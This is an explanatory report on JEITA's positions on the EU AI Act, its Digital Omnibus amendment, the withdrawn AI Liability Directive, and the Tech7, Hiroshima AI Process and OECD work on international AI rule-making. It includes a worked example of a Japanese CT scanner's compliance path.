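# JEITA's positions on the EU AI Act and international AI rule-making

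## JEITA and how the EU AI Act reaches Japanese exporters

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) is the trade body for Japan's electronics and IT industry. It comments on foreign AI rules in submissions to the European Commission, joint statements with technology associations from the other G7 countries, and joint work with European industry on data flows. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and the European law that concerns JEITA's members most directly. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages, and binds companies outside the EU when they sell AI systems in the EU.

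### Members, sales and the 2018 recommendations

Two electronics associations merged to form JEITA in 2000. It had 385 members in May 2026, 350 of them full members, according to its Chinese-language profile, *简介* (2026). NEC's chairman, Takashi Niino, leads it, with vice-chairs from Sony, Hitachi, Panasonic, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba, among others. The travel company JTB and the security firm Secom also hold seats, since JEITA now admits every kind of business as a full member. JEITA's *Profile* (2025) lists products ranging from televisions and servers to capacitors, semiconductors and medical electronics. So some members sell finished goods in Europe under their own names, while others sell parts for other companies' products, and the AI Act treats the two differently.

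In an October 2025 opinion on EU sustainability rules, JEITA (2025) put its members' combined turnover at nearly 11 trillion yen at home and 29 trillion yen abroad. Nearly three quarters of their sales therefore come from outside Japan. JEITA gave no separate figure for Europe, and the totals cover all products, with or without AI, so they don't show how much of the members' business the AI Act affects.

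JEITA has offices in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. The Brussels office shares the premises of a Japanese machinery exporters' association on the Rue de la Loi. JEITA is separate from the Japan Business Council in Europe (JBCE), a Brussels association of Japanese companies that operate in Europe.

JEITA set out its general view of AI before the Commission had proposed any AI law. In May 2018 its Technology Strategy Board published JEITA's *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018), which it meant for the Japanese government. ("Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name for a highly digital future society.) The board made five points:

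1. AI exists for the sake of society, so people should use it actively. Diagnosis support and assisted driving were the board's examples.
2. The public needs a wide and accurate understanding of AI, covering risks as well as benefits, and users should join the discussion alongside manufacturers.
3. Practical use of AI requires new social systems, including a legal safety net where the risks call for one.
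4. Countries should cooperate, and Japan should develop a domestic legal system compatible with laws abroad.
5. Japan should train and keep more AI specialists, and offer retraining to people already in work.

The third and fourth points bear most on foreign regulation. Under the third, JEITA accepted that a provider's responsibility continues after the sale. Providers should keep improving safety during use and supply systems to "record and monitor unnatural behavior". The AI Act later included versions of both ideas as legal duties. Under the fourth, JEITA asked Japan to fit its law to developments abroad. The board left liability open. An attachment listed, as matters for future discussion, how far providers and users should each be liable for damage and whether AI should have legal personhood.

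JEITA (2020) restated the five points as the basis of its position when it commented on the Commission's first plans for AI regulation. It revised them in December 2023, after the arrival of generative AI. The revised version, *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), has seven points. One of the additions is that developers, providers and users, including ordinary consumers, share responsibility. JEITA also warned against excessive regulation and replaced its earlier call for compatible law with a call for interoperability "with friendly countries that share values". Interoperable rules differ from country to country, but a company can meet several countries' rules with the same work.

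JEITA's members face few binding rules specific to AI in Japan. The country's parliament passed its first general AI law in May 2025. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy under the law, but it sets no penalties. A company that breaches its main duties under the EU Act can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Risk tiers, reach and roles

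The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a check by an outside body before sale. A lower tier carries only transparency duties: chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial. Most other systems face almost no specific obligations. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build, have separate rules.

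The EU AI Act can apply to companies based in Japan. Article 2(1), as reprinted by Better Regulation, covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider puts a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. The article also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. A Japanese company that used AI on servers in Japan to analyse X-rays for a clinic in Lyon would therefore come under the Act, even if it had shipped no equipment.

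The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It has to manage risks over the product's whole life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and run a quality management system. It must also monitor the product after sale. A provider outside the EU has to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative inside it, who keeps the documents available to the authorities for ten years and answers their questions. The importer is the firm in the EU that brings in a system bearing a foreign company's name, and it must confirm that the provider has done all this before the system goes on sale. In a large Japanese group the importer will often be the European sales subsidiary, so the same group can have duties as both provider and importer.

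Before a product is sold, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this alone. For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which may involve a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, make either route easier because authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and then persuade an assessor.

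### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The standards came late, and so did the national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act, and the result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, gave as one reason for the postponement the wish that companies should have standards and guidelines in hand first. Timetables from 2024 are now wrong on the dates that matter most to exporters. As of December 2026 these apply:

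| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; measures on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 |
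| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The dates for the high-risk rules are fixed, so companies cannot count on another extension if the standards are delayed again. But the legislators told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

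Several other amendments affect which electronics fall into the high-risk class. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only assists the user, improves performance or automates a convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer falls into this class just because it needs outside assessment for radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference. That exclusion could matter a good deal to makers of wireless consumer goods.

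The European Union treated machinery differently, moving it to the part of Annex I where sector law governs and the AI Act applies only in small part. Makers of factory robots will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay under both the AI Act and sector law, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing safety law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced. The Commission has yet to adopt the acts that will determine how much relief this brings.

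The omnibus made the rules stricter for component suppliers. A firm that supplies an AI model, tool or component for someone else's high-risk system is not the provider, but it must agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and help it will give. The 2024 text already contained this duty, but the omnibus added AI models to the list and made breaches subject to fines of up to 3% of turnover. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Under a separate rule, if a customer turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the company must hand over documentation and explain known failure modes, unless it clearly specified beforehand that the system must not be converted in this way. For a Japanese parts maker, including that restriction in the product terms may be the cheapest compliance measure.

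### A CT scanner, from Japan to a German hospital

A Japanese company might sell CT scanners in Germany under its own brand and include software, licensed from a smaller Japanese firm, that marks possible lung nodules for the radiologist.

Medical devices remain under both regimes. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* cites a commentator who, as a rule of thumb, puts the high-risk threshold at roughly class IIa, the device class from which a notified body must sign off. A CT scanner is above that threshold because it emits ionising radiation. The nodule software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger patients, and a missed tumour plausibly does. Software that only schedules appointments would not count. Noise reduction is a harder case. The maker could call it performance optimisation, but a filter that smooths away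 a small lesion endangers the patient, so the exception for dangerous failures would still make it a safety component.

The scanner company is the provider, because its name is on the product. The software firm is a component supplier and needs the written agreement. The German sales subsidiary is the importer, and the hospital is the deployer. The company already needs an authorised representative under the EU's device rules. It may be able to widen that representative's mandate, but the mandate has to cover the AI Act's tasks expressly.

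The documentation must describe the software's intended purpose, design, risk controls and test results, and how a radiologist can overrule it. It must also show where the training data came from and why they suit the place of use. This can be awkward for an exporter whose software was trained mostly on scans from Japanese hospitals, because the company needs evidence that it works on European patients and the licensor holds much of the relevant information. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how the device rules and the AI Act interact. OpenRegulatory's guide to it, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), advises that manufacturers can build the AI controls into their existing quality system and technical file, provided they cover both sets of requirements in full.

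A notified body then assesses the scanner under the medical device procedure and checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. Bodies already designated for medical devices can check the AI requirements if their national authority has verified certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Device law requires a notified body for this class, so the company cannot use the self-assessment option that the omnibus confirms for some products whose makers apply harmonised standards throughout. Once the scanner passes, the company signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

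These requirements apply to the company from 2 August 2028. If it has lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model in the EU before that date, it may keep selling further units without new certification until the design changes significantly. This exemption suits hardware better than software, because a scanner may stay in production for years while its detection model is retrained several times, and each retrained version could count as a significant change. If a state-run hospital counts as a public authority, even an unchanged scanner intended for its use must comply by 2 August 2030.

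## What JEITA asked the EU to change in its AI and liability rules

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act. It planned mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and a voluntary quality label for others. JEITA replied on 13 June 2020. The Commission's questionnaire limited many answers to 500 characters, so JEITA set out the rest of its views in a 15-page paper.

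### Guidelines before law

JEITA supported the Commission's aims and its risk-based approach, but it did not want a new law yet. It argued that AI was changing fast and that the Commission needed more time to identify the high-risk applications, so regularly updated guidelines would be better for now. Other business groups were more open to legislation. The European technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) proposed a regulatory framework that same month. In September, JBCE's *Reply to Inception Impact Assessment on AI* (2020) accepted regulation of high-risk AI, provided that industry set the detailed requirements through non-binding rules.

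If the Commission legislated anyway, JEITA wanted a clear definition of high risk that matched the work of international standards bodies. The White Paper had left room to treat some uses, such as recruitment, as high-risk whatever their sector. JEITA opposed such exceptions because any application might then become high-risk. It wanted regulators to check first whether existing law already dealt with the risks of the whole product, as it thought the law did for physical safety in healthcare and railways. It also wanted them to test any new framework in a pilot.

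JEITA wanted lighter requirements, or none, where "independent and redundant fail-safe systems" already kept the risk down. By this reasoning, AI that controls a train's speed would need less scrutiny if a separate conventional system could always stop the train. This approach is sound for physical hazards, but decisions such as loan refusals have no equivalent fail-safe.

JEITA's risk ratings help explain its preferences. It called danger to safety a very important concern and breaches of fundamental rights an important one. It was "neutral" on discrimination, unexplained decisions, inaccuracy and the difficulty of getting compensation, and wrote that these four concerns were not specific to AI and "should not be over-emphasized". JEITA answered "None" when the Commission asked which use of AI worried it most.

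Rights and consumer groups cared most about the harms that JEITA had rated neutral. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, saw "a worrying gap" for discriminatory and surveillance technologies, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2021). Her organisation also objected that the draft left companies too much room to regulate themselves. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament's Greens group, called the procedural requirements "a mere smokescreen". According to *EUのAIに関するフレームワーク*, a briefing from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the consumer organisation BEUC found the proposal disappointing and too narrow. BEUC complained, for example, that the high-risk list left out AI that assesses risk for health insurance, which the enacted Act does list as high-risk.

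JEITA's case is fairly strong for physical products. The maker of a scanner or a train already answers to a regulator and often to an outside assessor, so a second set of paperwork may add little safety. The case is weak for hiring, credit or insurance. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that software was involved, let alone show that it was biased, and guidelines give that person nothing to enforce. Voluntary commitments don't solve this problem. JEITA (2026) publishes a collection of its members' AI ethics initiatives, but a company's description of its own policy is poor evidence that it follows the policy. The critics didn't get everything they wanted either, since providers still assess themselves for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III.

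JEITA was right that AI would develop faster than legislators could draft rules for it. The Commission's 2021 text had no rules for general-purpose models, so the legislators had to add them during the negotiations. But this also supports making the law easy to update, which JEITA requested as a fallback. The Commission must now assess every year whether the high-risk list needs amending, as AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* notes.

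### Trade secrets, training data and human oversight

JEITA rated all six types of requirement proposed in the White Paper, including data quality, record keeping and human oversight, as important or very important. Its objections were about how far the requirements should go.

JEITA opposed any duty to give source code or algorithms to the authorities, because companies compete on them. It said an authority that needed such information should give clear reasons, ask for as little as possible and keep it confidential. It also feared that trade secrets would leak from outside assessors.

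JEITA called it impractical to keep every data set used over years of development. A duty to keep them all could also conflict with privacy law, which can require a company to delete personal information it no longer needs.

Makers often retrain an AI system on new data after sale. JEITA argued that the EU should not require this retraining to happen within its borders, and that the methods should follow internationally shared practice. It also opposed limiting training to data that comply with EU rules, because companies operating in Europe would have less data. This last request is hard to defend because, taken literally, it would let a company sell a system in Europe after training it on data that nobody could lawfully have collected there.

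JEITA agreed that unbiased data is important but thought some bias was unavoidable. It argued that companies should be free to use a biased data set if their algorithms can correct for the bias. It added that without a definition of equality, nobody can say how much remaining bias is acceptable. Definitions of equality can conflict. For example, if men and women in the data differ in qualifications, a hiring tool usually can't recommend equal shares of both while also wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting them at equal rates.

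JEITA wanted exemptions from human oversight where the design already removes the risk, or where an automated check has proved more accurate than a human one. It warned that too much human involvement could hold back systems in which machines communicate directly with each other. It also had doubts about the White Paper's example of a driverless car that stops when visibility is poor, because a fail-safe can itself cause an accident. In medicine it favoured AI that assists doctors over full automation.

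On face recognition, JEITA chose the answer that would allow remote biometric identification in public places only in certain cases or under certain conditions. But it doubted that the EU needed broad new rules, since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covered biometric data and the COVID-19 pandemic had shown that privacy must be balanced against protecting life. JEITA wanted any new rules to cover only systematic, large-scale surveillance. It also asked whether a shared car or an unmanned shuttle counts as a public place, and whether the rules would apply to face authentication used to prevent the theft of a shared car.

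JEITA answered "rather not" on the voluntary label for lower-risk AI. It expected a crowd of similar or incompatible labels that would confuse buyers.

### Japanese reactions to the 2021 proposal

JEITA (2023) lists an opinion on the Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal among its policy activities but gives only the title, so it is unclear what changes JEITA asked the EU to make. The list, last updated in March 2025, includes no opinion on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. JEITA may still have issued one, because the list gives only examples.

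JEITA told its own government about its concerns with the Commission's proposal. In February 2021, JEITA's *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021) backed METI's plan to govern AI in Japan through non-binding guidance. That September, five months after the Commission's proposal, JEITA commented on the resulting guidelines in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」に関する意見* (2021). It feared that the binding rules Japanese exporters have to obey in Europe and the United States would in effect spread to Japan and stop the Japanese guidelines from working properly. It wanted METI to press foreign authorities to take the guidelines into account.

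In the same comments, JEITA asked METI to give users of AI a share of the responsibility, because they often choose the data and decide where and for what purpose the AI is used. It was also concerned that a customer with more bargaining power than a subcontracted developer might decide how to train and use a system but leave the developer with the risk.

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, commented on the proposal article by article in its *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act*. It asked for clearer definitions, especially of "safety component", and wanted users to be responsible for misuse that the provider had warned against. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Keidanren asked what this meant and wanted obligations that were realistic and verifiable. The enacted Article 10 softens the requirement with the words "to the best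 extent possible". Keidanren also wanted to drop the duty to consider the geographical setting in which a system will be used, but the legislators kept it. Citing the trade agreement between Japan and the EU, it wanted authorities to ask a company for an explanation before seeking its source code.

JBCE supported a general framework for trustworthy AI. It asked for a clear definition of AI, a clear division of responsibilities between providers and users, and work on standards with international organisations.

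### The AI Liability Directive

In 2020 JEITA called the existing liability rules robust and wanted changes only to fix "significant and demonstrable shortcomings". The Commission nevertheless proposed two directives in September 2022. One revised the Product Liability Directive, which lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving fault. The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

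JEITA (2022) welcomed the AI Liability Directive in comments dated 28 November 2022, and asked for changes on three points:

- **Damage.** The draft did not define it, so the scope of claims could differ widely between member states. JEITA wanted a clearer and narrower definition, like the one in the product liability proposal.
- **Timing.** The directive relied on terms from the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. JEITA wanted them to finish the Act first, or at least to coordinate the two closely.
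- **Users.** Article 4(3) described failings by users that would help a claimant, such as ignoring the instructions. JEITA wanted to add duties to install the provider's updates and to keep the system secure, for example with patches.

JEITA's request about users would have shifted some of the risk from providers to their customers. A hospital that didn't install a patch for a scanner would have been easier to sue, and the scanner's maker could more easily have denied responsibility. That is fair when an update is safe and simple to install. But a hospital may have good reason to test an update before using it with patients, and JEITA proposed no exception for this.

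The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Companies therefore avoided the new presumptions. JEITA had also wanted more harmonisation, but fault-based claims still fall under differing national laws.

The revised Product Liability Directive did pass in 2024. It covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lists the kinds of damage people can claim for. According to its recitals, a court can reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person negligently failed to install an update. This is close to what JEITA had wanted from the other directive, but it applies to the injured person's negligence, not that of a hospital or employer using the system.

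### JEITA's 2020 requests and the enacted AI Act

The EU rejected JEITA's main request by passing a binding law. The Act matches what JEITA wanted on two smaller points. It does not confine retraining to the EU, and it has voluntary codes of conduct instead of the quality label. Six other requests compare as follows.

| JEITA's request in 2020 | The Act as enacted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
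| A clear definition of high risk, with relief where fail-safes reduce the danger | Article 6 and Annexes I and III define the class by lists, which the Commission can amend in part. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but there is no general exemption for fail-safes. | Partly met |
| No handover of source code | Under Article 74, authorities can demand it if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. | Partly met |
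| No duty to keep all training data | Articles 18 and 19 require providers to keep documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months. They do not have to keep every data set, but authorities can demand access to the data used. | Partly met |
| A pilot before regulation | Article 57 requires national sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision. | Partly met |
| Assessment bodies outside the EU | Article 39 allows them if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. | Partly met |
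| No broad new rules on biometrics beyond the GDPR | Article 5 bans live face recognition by police in public places, with listed exceptions. Annex III makes most other remote identification high-risk. | Refused |

The source-code rule changed most clearly in the direction JEITA wanted. The 2021 draft, as Keidanren quoted it, required only that access be necessary and that authorities give reasons for the request. Legislators added a requirement that authorities first exhaust other checks or find them insufficient.

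The sandboxes match JEITA's request less closely, because JEITA wanted a trial of the rules and a sandbox mainly tests products. Spain launched a pilot sandbox in 2022 to try out the future requirements, but the legislators did not wait for its results. JEITA got an answer to one of its questions about biometrics. Software that only confirms that a driver is who they claim to be counts as verification, which is outside the high-risk category for remote identification.

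None of these matches shows that JEITA changed the law. The Commission received more than 1,200 contributions to its White Paper consultation, and Keidanren and others later raised the same objections. The White Paper had already proposed accepting foreign assessment bodies under mutual recognition agreements, so Article 39 follows the Commission's original plan. JEITA had also warned that assessments would be slow if the assessors lacked expertise. That concern proved fair, as *AI 規正論 2.0*, a Japanese paper on conformity assessment, lists the EU assessment bodies' lack of readiness as one reason for the later delay.

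### The Digital Omnibus

JEITA has no known submission on the Digital Omnibus on AI. Neither JEITA nor JBCE signed either of two large industry statements on it in spring 2026.

Nearly 50 associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) on 12 March. They complained that makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment would have to prove compliance twice, under product safety law and under the AI Act. They wanted to move all such products to Section B of Annex I, where sector law governs. They cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000. The demand fits JEITA's 2020 argument for starting from existing sector law, but that doesn't mean JEITA endorsed the statement.

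Fifteen associations backed the same move in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which they signed on 10 April. Parliament had included the move in the position it adopted by 569 votes to 45, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), but the legislators ultimately moved only machinery. The associations also asked for a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated output, including for new systems. The final law gave four months, and only to systems already on sale.

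The signatories also wanted to exempt providers from registering systems that the providers themselves had judged not to be high-risk, which revives the dispute over self-assessment. The case for keeping registration is strong, because it takes a company some effort but without it outsiders would struggle to learn that a provider had exempted itself. A trade law newsletter from National Chengchi University (2026) reported that the EU's data protection authorities had already warned in January that simplification must not come at the expense of fundamental rights.

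The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2026) was among the 22 signatories of BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* of 26 May on the separate omnibus for data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. JEITA did comment on the EU's sustainability omnibus in October 2025, and its activity plan for fiscal 2026, *2026年度 事業計画* (2026), lists the simplification of environmental rules among the developments relevant to its work.

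## The Tech7 joint statements, the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD

JEITA also addresses the G7 governments jointly with technology associations from the other member countries. Their group, Tech7, began in 2021 under the British G7 presidency. Its nine members are JEITA, techUK, Germany's Bitkom, Italy's Anitec-Assinform, Canada's TECHNATION, the American association ITI, AFNUM and Numeum from France, and DIGITALEUROPE for the EU. The group publishes joint statements on AI, data flows, cybersecurity and skills shortly before G7 ministers or leaders meet.

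Tech7's *Enabling Trust, Innovation, and Prosperity in the Digital Age* (2025) describes the associations' work as finding "consensus positions". A consensus text shows what JEITA accepted, but not what it proposed or conceded. The 2023 statement is probably the closest to JEITA's own priorities, because Japan held the G7 presidency that year and the presiding country's association appears to lead the group, as TECHNATION did in Canada's year. The 2023 statement also cites two Japanese cybersecurity frameworks by name.

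Tech7's 2023 joint position on source code differed from JEITA's own. In 2020, JEITA had opposed a duty to hand over source code but had also set out how authorities should behave if they needed to see it. Tech7 asked governments not to "take any action that requires access to source code", and attached no such conditions.

JEITA publicly supports the joint texts. It published its own Japanese version of the 2026 declaration, and its representative director, Kazushige Nobutani, attended the launch in Paris on 28 May. G7 ministers also attended, though none from Japan or the UK, according to *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement* (Breare, 2026).

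### The Hiroshima principles, the code and the OECD

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, in response to generative AI. On 30 October, G7 leaders welcomed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). Both are voluntary and address organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", chiefly foundation models and generative AI. In December, ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds or uses such systems and added a twelfth, on responsible use.

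The code turns each of the 11 principles into more detailed actions. Before releasing a system, developers should have people inside and outside the company test it and reduce the risks that testing reveals. After release, they should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They should publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose how they manage risk. The code also covers security against theft, watermarks or similar marks on AI output, safety research, and the protection of personal data and copyright. Its tenth action, developing and using international technical standards, matters most for JEITA's argument about interoperable rules.

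The code builds on the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The principles set out five broad values: benefit to people and the planet, respect for human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. They also include policy advice for governments, which since the update has covered making national rules interoperable. The code gives developers more practical instructions, such as sharing incident reports, whereas the OECD principles cover accountability in general terms.

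In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies apply the code (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answered 39 questions on seven themes, and the OECD published the answers without checking them. The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, at an event that Tech7 organised (OECD, 2026). This version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

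### What JEITA's members disclose

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. At least three JEITA members, NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi, reported in both years. JEITA's *協会案内 2026-2027* (2026) lists 12 companies at the head of the association, including these three. The other nine, among them Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric, have not reported. That is a low turnout for a process that JEITA wants governments to build on. It is partly understandable because the G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced AI, and many electronics makers only put other companies' models into their products. But the second version of the framework is also open to those companies.

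Hitachi is in a similar position, since it has no large language model of its own and mostly serves businesses and governments. Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) classes AI as high-risk if it affects human life or fundamental rights, or influences people's emotions and thoughts. A specialised committee assesses high-risk projects. An organisation independent of the developers checks the quality of AI systems, and customers run their own acceptance tests. Hitachi shares information about the data it used to tune a customer's system only with that customer. It has no incentive scheme for disclosing risks or vulnerabilities.

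These answers describe procedures but give no results. Hitachi reports that it measures accuracy and bias, but not how accurate or biased its systems are. It also defines high-risk systems differently from the AI Act, so it has to classify its systems again for Europe.

NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) discloses less. NEC keeps its detailed AI governance rules confidential, and it explains problems to the customers concerned but does not report incidents publicly. Under "independent external testing", it includes tests by in-house or group-company teams that are separate from the project. NEC also has outside parties assess the security of its generative AI.

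### Tech7's requests on AI, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, a month before the Hiroshima summit, the Tech7 associations issued a statement asking the G7 to keep working from the OECD AI Principles and to respect industry-led standards, especially those of ISO and IEC, the two main international technical standards bodies. They also supported regulatory sandboxes that span more than one country. G7 ministers stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" in their own declaration that month, according to Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance*. But they accepted that G7 members might use different policies to reach the same goal.

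By 2024 the code existed, and the associations turned to how companies should apply it. All nine signed Tech7's *Tech 7 Joint Declaration* (2024) in April. In October, Tech7 (2024) restated the declaration's position that any AI regulation should be risk-based and favourable to innovation. It wanted countries to share definitions of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and a common understanding of risk thresholds, benchmarks and fairness. It also wanted the principles to apply differently to companies at different points in the supply chain.

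The associations went too far in calling co-design with the technology industry "the only way" to achieve effective governance. Companies know which tests are practical, but they have a reason to prefer cheap ones. The people a system screens for jobs or loans may notice harms that its developers miss, but co-design with industry alone gives them no part in writing the rules.

In February 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Tech7 (2025) recommended that developers test a system thoroughly and assess its risks, with clear measures of success, before releasing it. It wanted voluntary guidelines to spell out the responsibilities of model providers, business suppliers and small firms that build on other companies' models. It also proposed "international oversight mechanisms" that respect national sovereignty, but did not explain who would run them or what they could do.

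Tech7 made its most ambitious institutional proposals that June, before the G7 summit in Canada. It asked for a G7 AI Regulatory Alignment Group to coordinate the members' rules, and for "certification pathways for high-impact advanced AI systems". Certification would have added a check that the reporting framework lacks. The associations did not say who would certify a system, against which standard, or whether the EU would accept the certificate. They still wanted the code to be voluntary, but now asked for national sandboxes instead of cross-border ones.

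In May 2026, Tech7 (2026) called on G7 leaders to treat the Hiroshima process as the "primary multilateral framework for AI governance interoperability". It wanted the principles and code to become the common basis for G7 members' approaches to transparency, accountability and bias. But most of its AI chapter covers adoption: national plans for particular industries, computing capacity, access to data, and help for small firms. The associations argued that governance "is not sufficient without large-scale deployment". The chapter does not repeat the alignment group, the certification pathways or the call for testing before release.

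The Tech7 associations have consistently wanted voluntary commitments and international standards written largely by industry. Their main concern shifted from the lack of shared terms and clear roles in 2024 to the slow spread of AI through the economy by 2026. G7 governments had moved the same way, adopting an AI Adoption Roadmap in 2025, so Tech7 was following them at least as much as leading them.

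### The ministers' answer in May 2026

The G7 digital ministers met in Paris the day after Tech7 published its declaration. Their text overlaps with Tech7's much more on adoption than on regulation.

| Tech7's request, 28 May 2026 | The ministers' declaration, 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make the Hiroshima process the primary framework for interoperability | Calls the revised reporting framework "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for more coherent risk assessment and reporting |
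| Use the principles and code to align G7 approaches | No commitment to align laws; plans talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare |
| Coordinate rules on liability, transparency and conformity assessment | No commitment |
| Use industry-driven standards to reduce differences between rules | Welcomes continued work by a contact group on digital standards, with no specific commitment on AI |
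| Carry out the AI Adoption Roadmap with firm timelines and industry plans | Supports adoption by small firms and offers them a self-assessment tool, but sets no such timelines |
| Support open-source AI | Adopts a shared vocabulary for degrees of AI openness |

Breare wrote that the ministers' statement reflected many Tech7 priorities, which is fair for small firms, open models and data flows. But he also listed "common regulatory frameworks between G7 nations" among the agreed priorities, and the G7 declaration contains no such commitment. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), also slightly overstates the outcome. It reports that the ministers recognised the Hiroshima process as an important platform, but they used that phrase only for the reporting framework.

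The ministers thanked Tech7, along with business, labour and youth groups, but this is weak evidence of influence. Officials normally negotiate such declarations well in advance, so a text published one day earlier probably changed little, though the associations may have lobbied governments before then.

### Can a voluntary code make different laws fit together?

Tech7's central claim is that a voluntary code and international standards can make differing national laws compatible. It wants to reduce the duplicate work companies face when laws differ. For example, a company that sells the same hiring software in three countries may have to classify its risks, test it for bias and document the results three times. If the three laws used the same terms and accepted the same tests, the company could do most of this work once.

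The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so software that counts as AI under one will usually count as AI under the other. European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms and concepts, as a European standard. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Hiroshima code can therefore influence European rules, but following it does not automatically satisfy them.

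World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This is why Tech7 keeps citing the WTO alongside ISO and IEC. The EU can invoke the exception, however, by arguing that a standard written to help companies manage AI does not protect fundamental rights well enough.

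ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. The AI Act also requires a quality management system, but one that ensures that each high-risk product meets the law, so European standards bodies drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse many of its procedures and records, but it still has to add whatever else the Act requires. In a March 2025 presentation, NEC (2025) listed the AI Act, a Colorado bill, the Hiroshima process, the OECD principles and ISO/IEC 42001 together, and said that companies had to respond to new rules as well as existing law.

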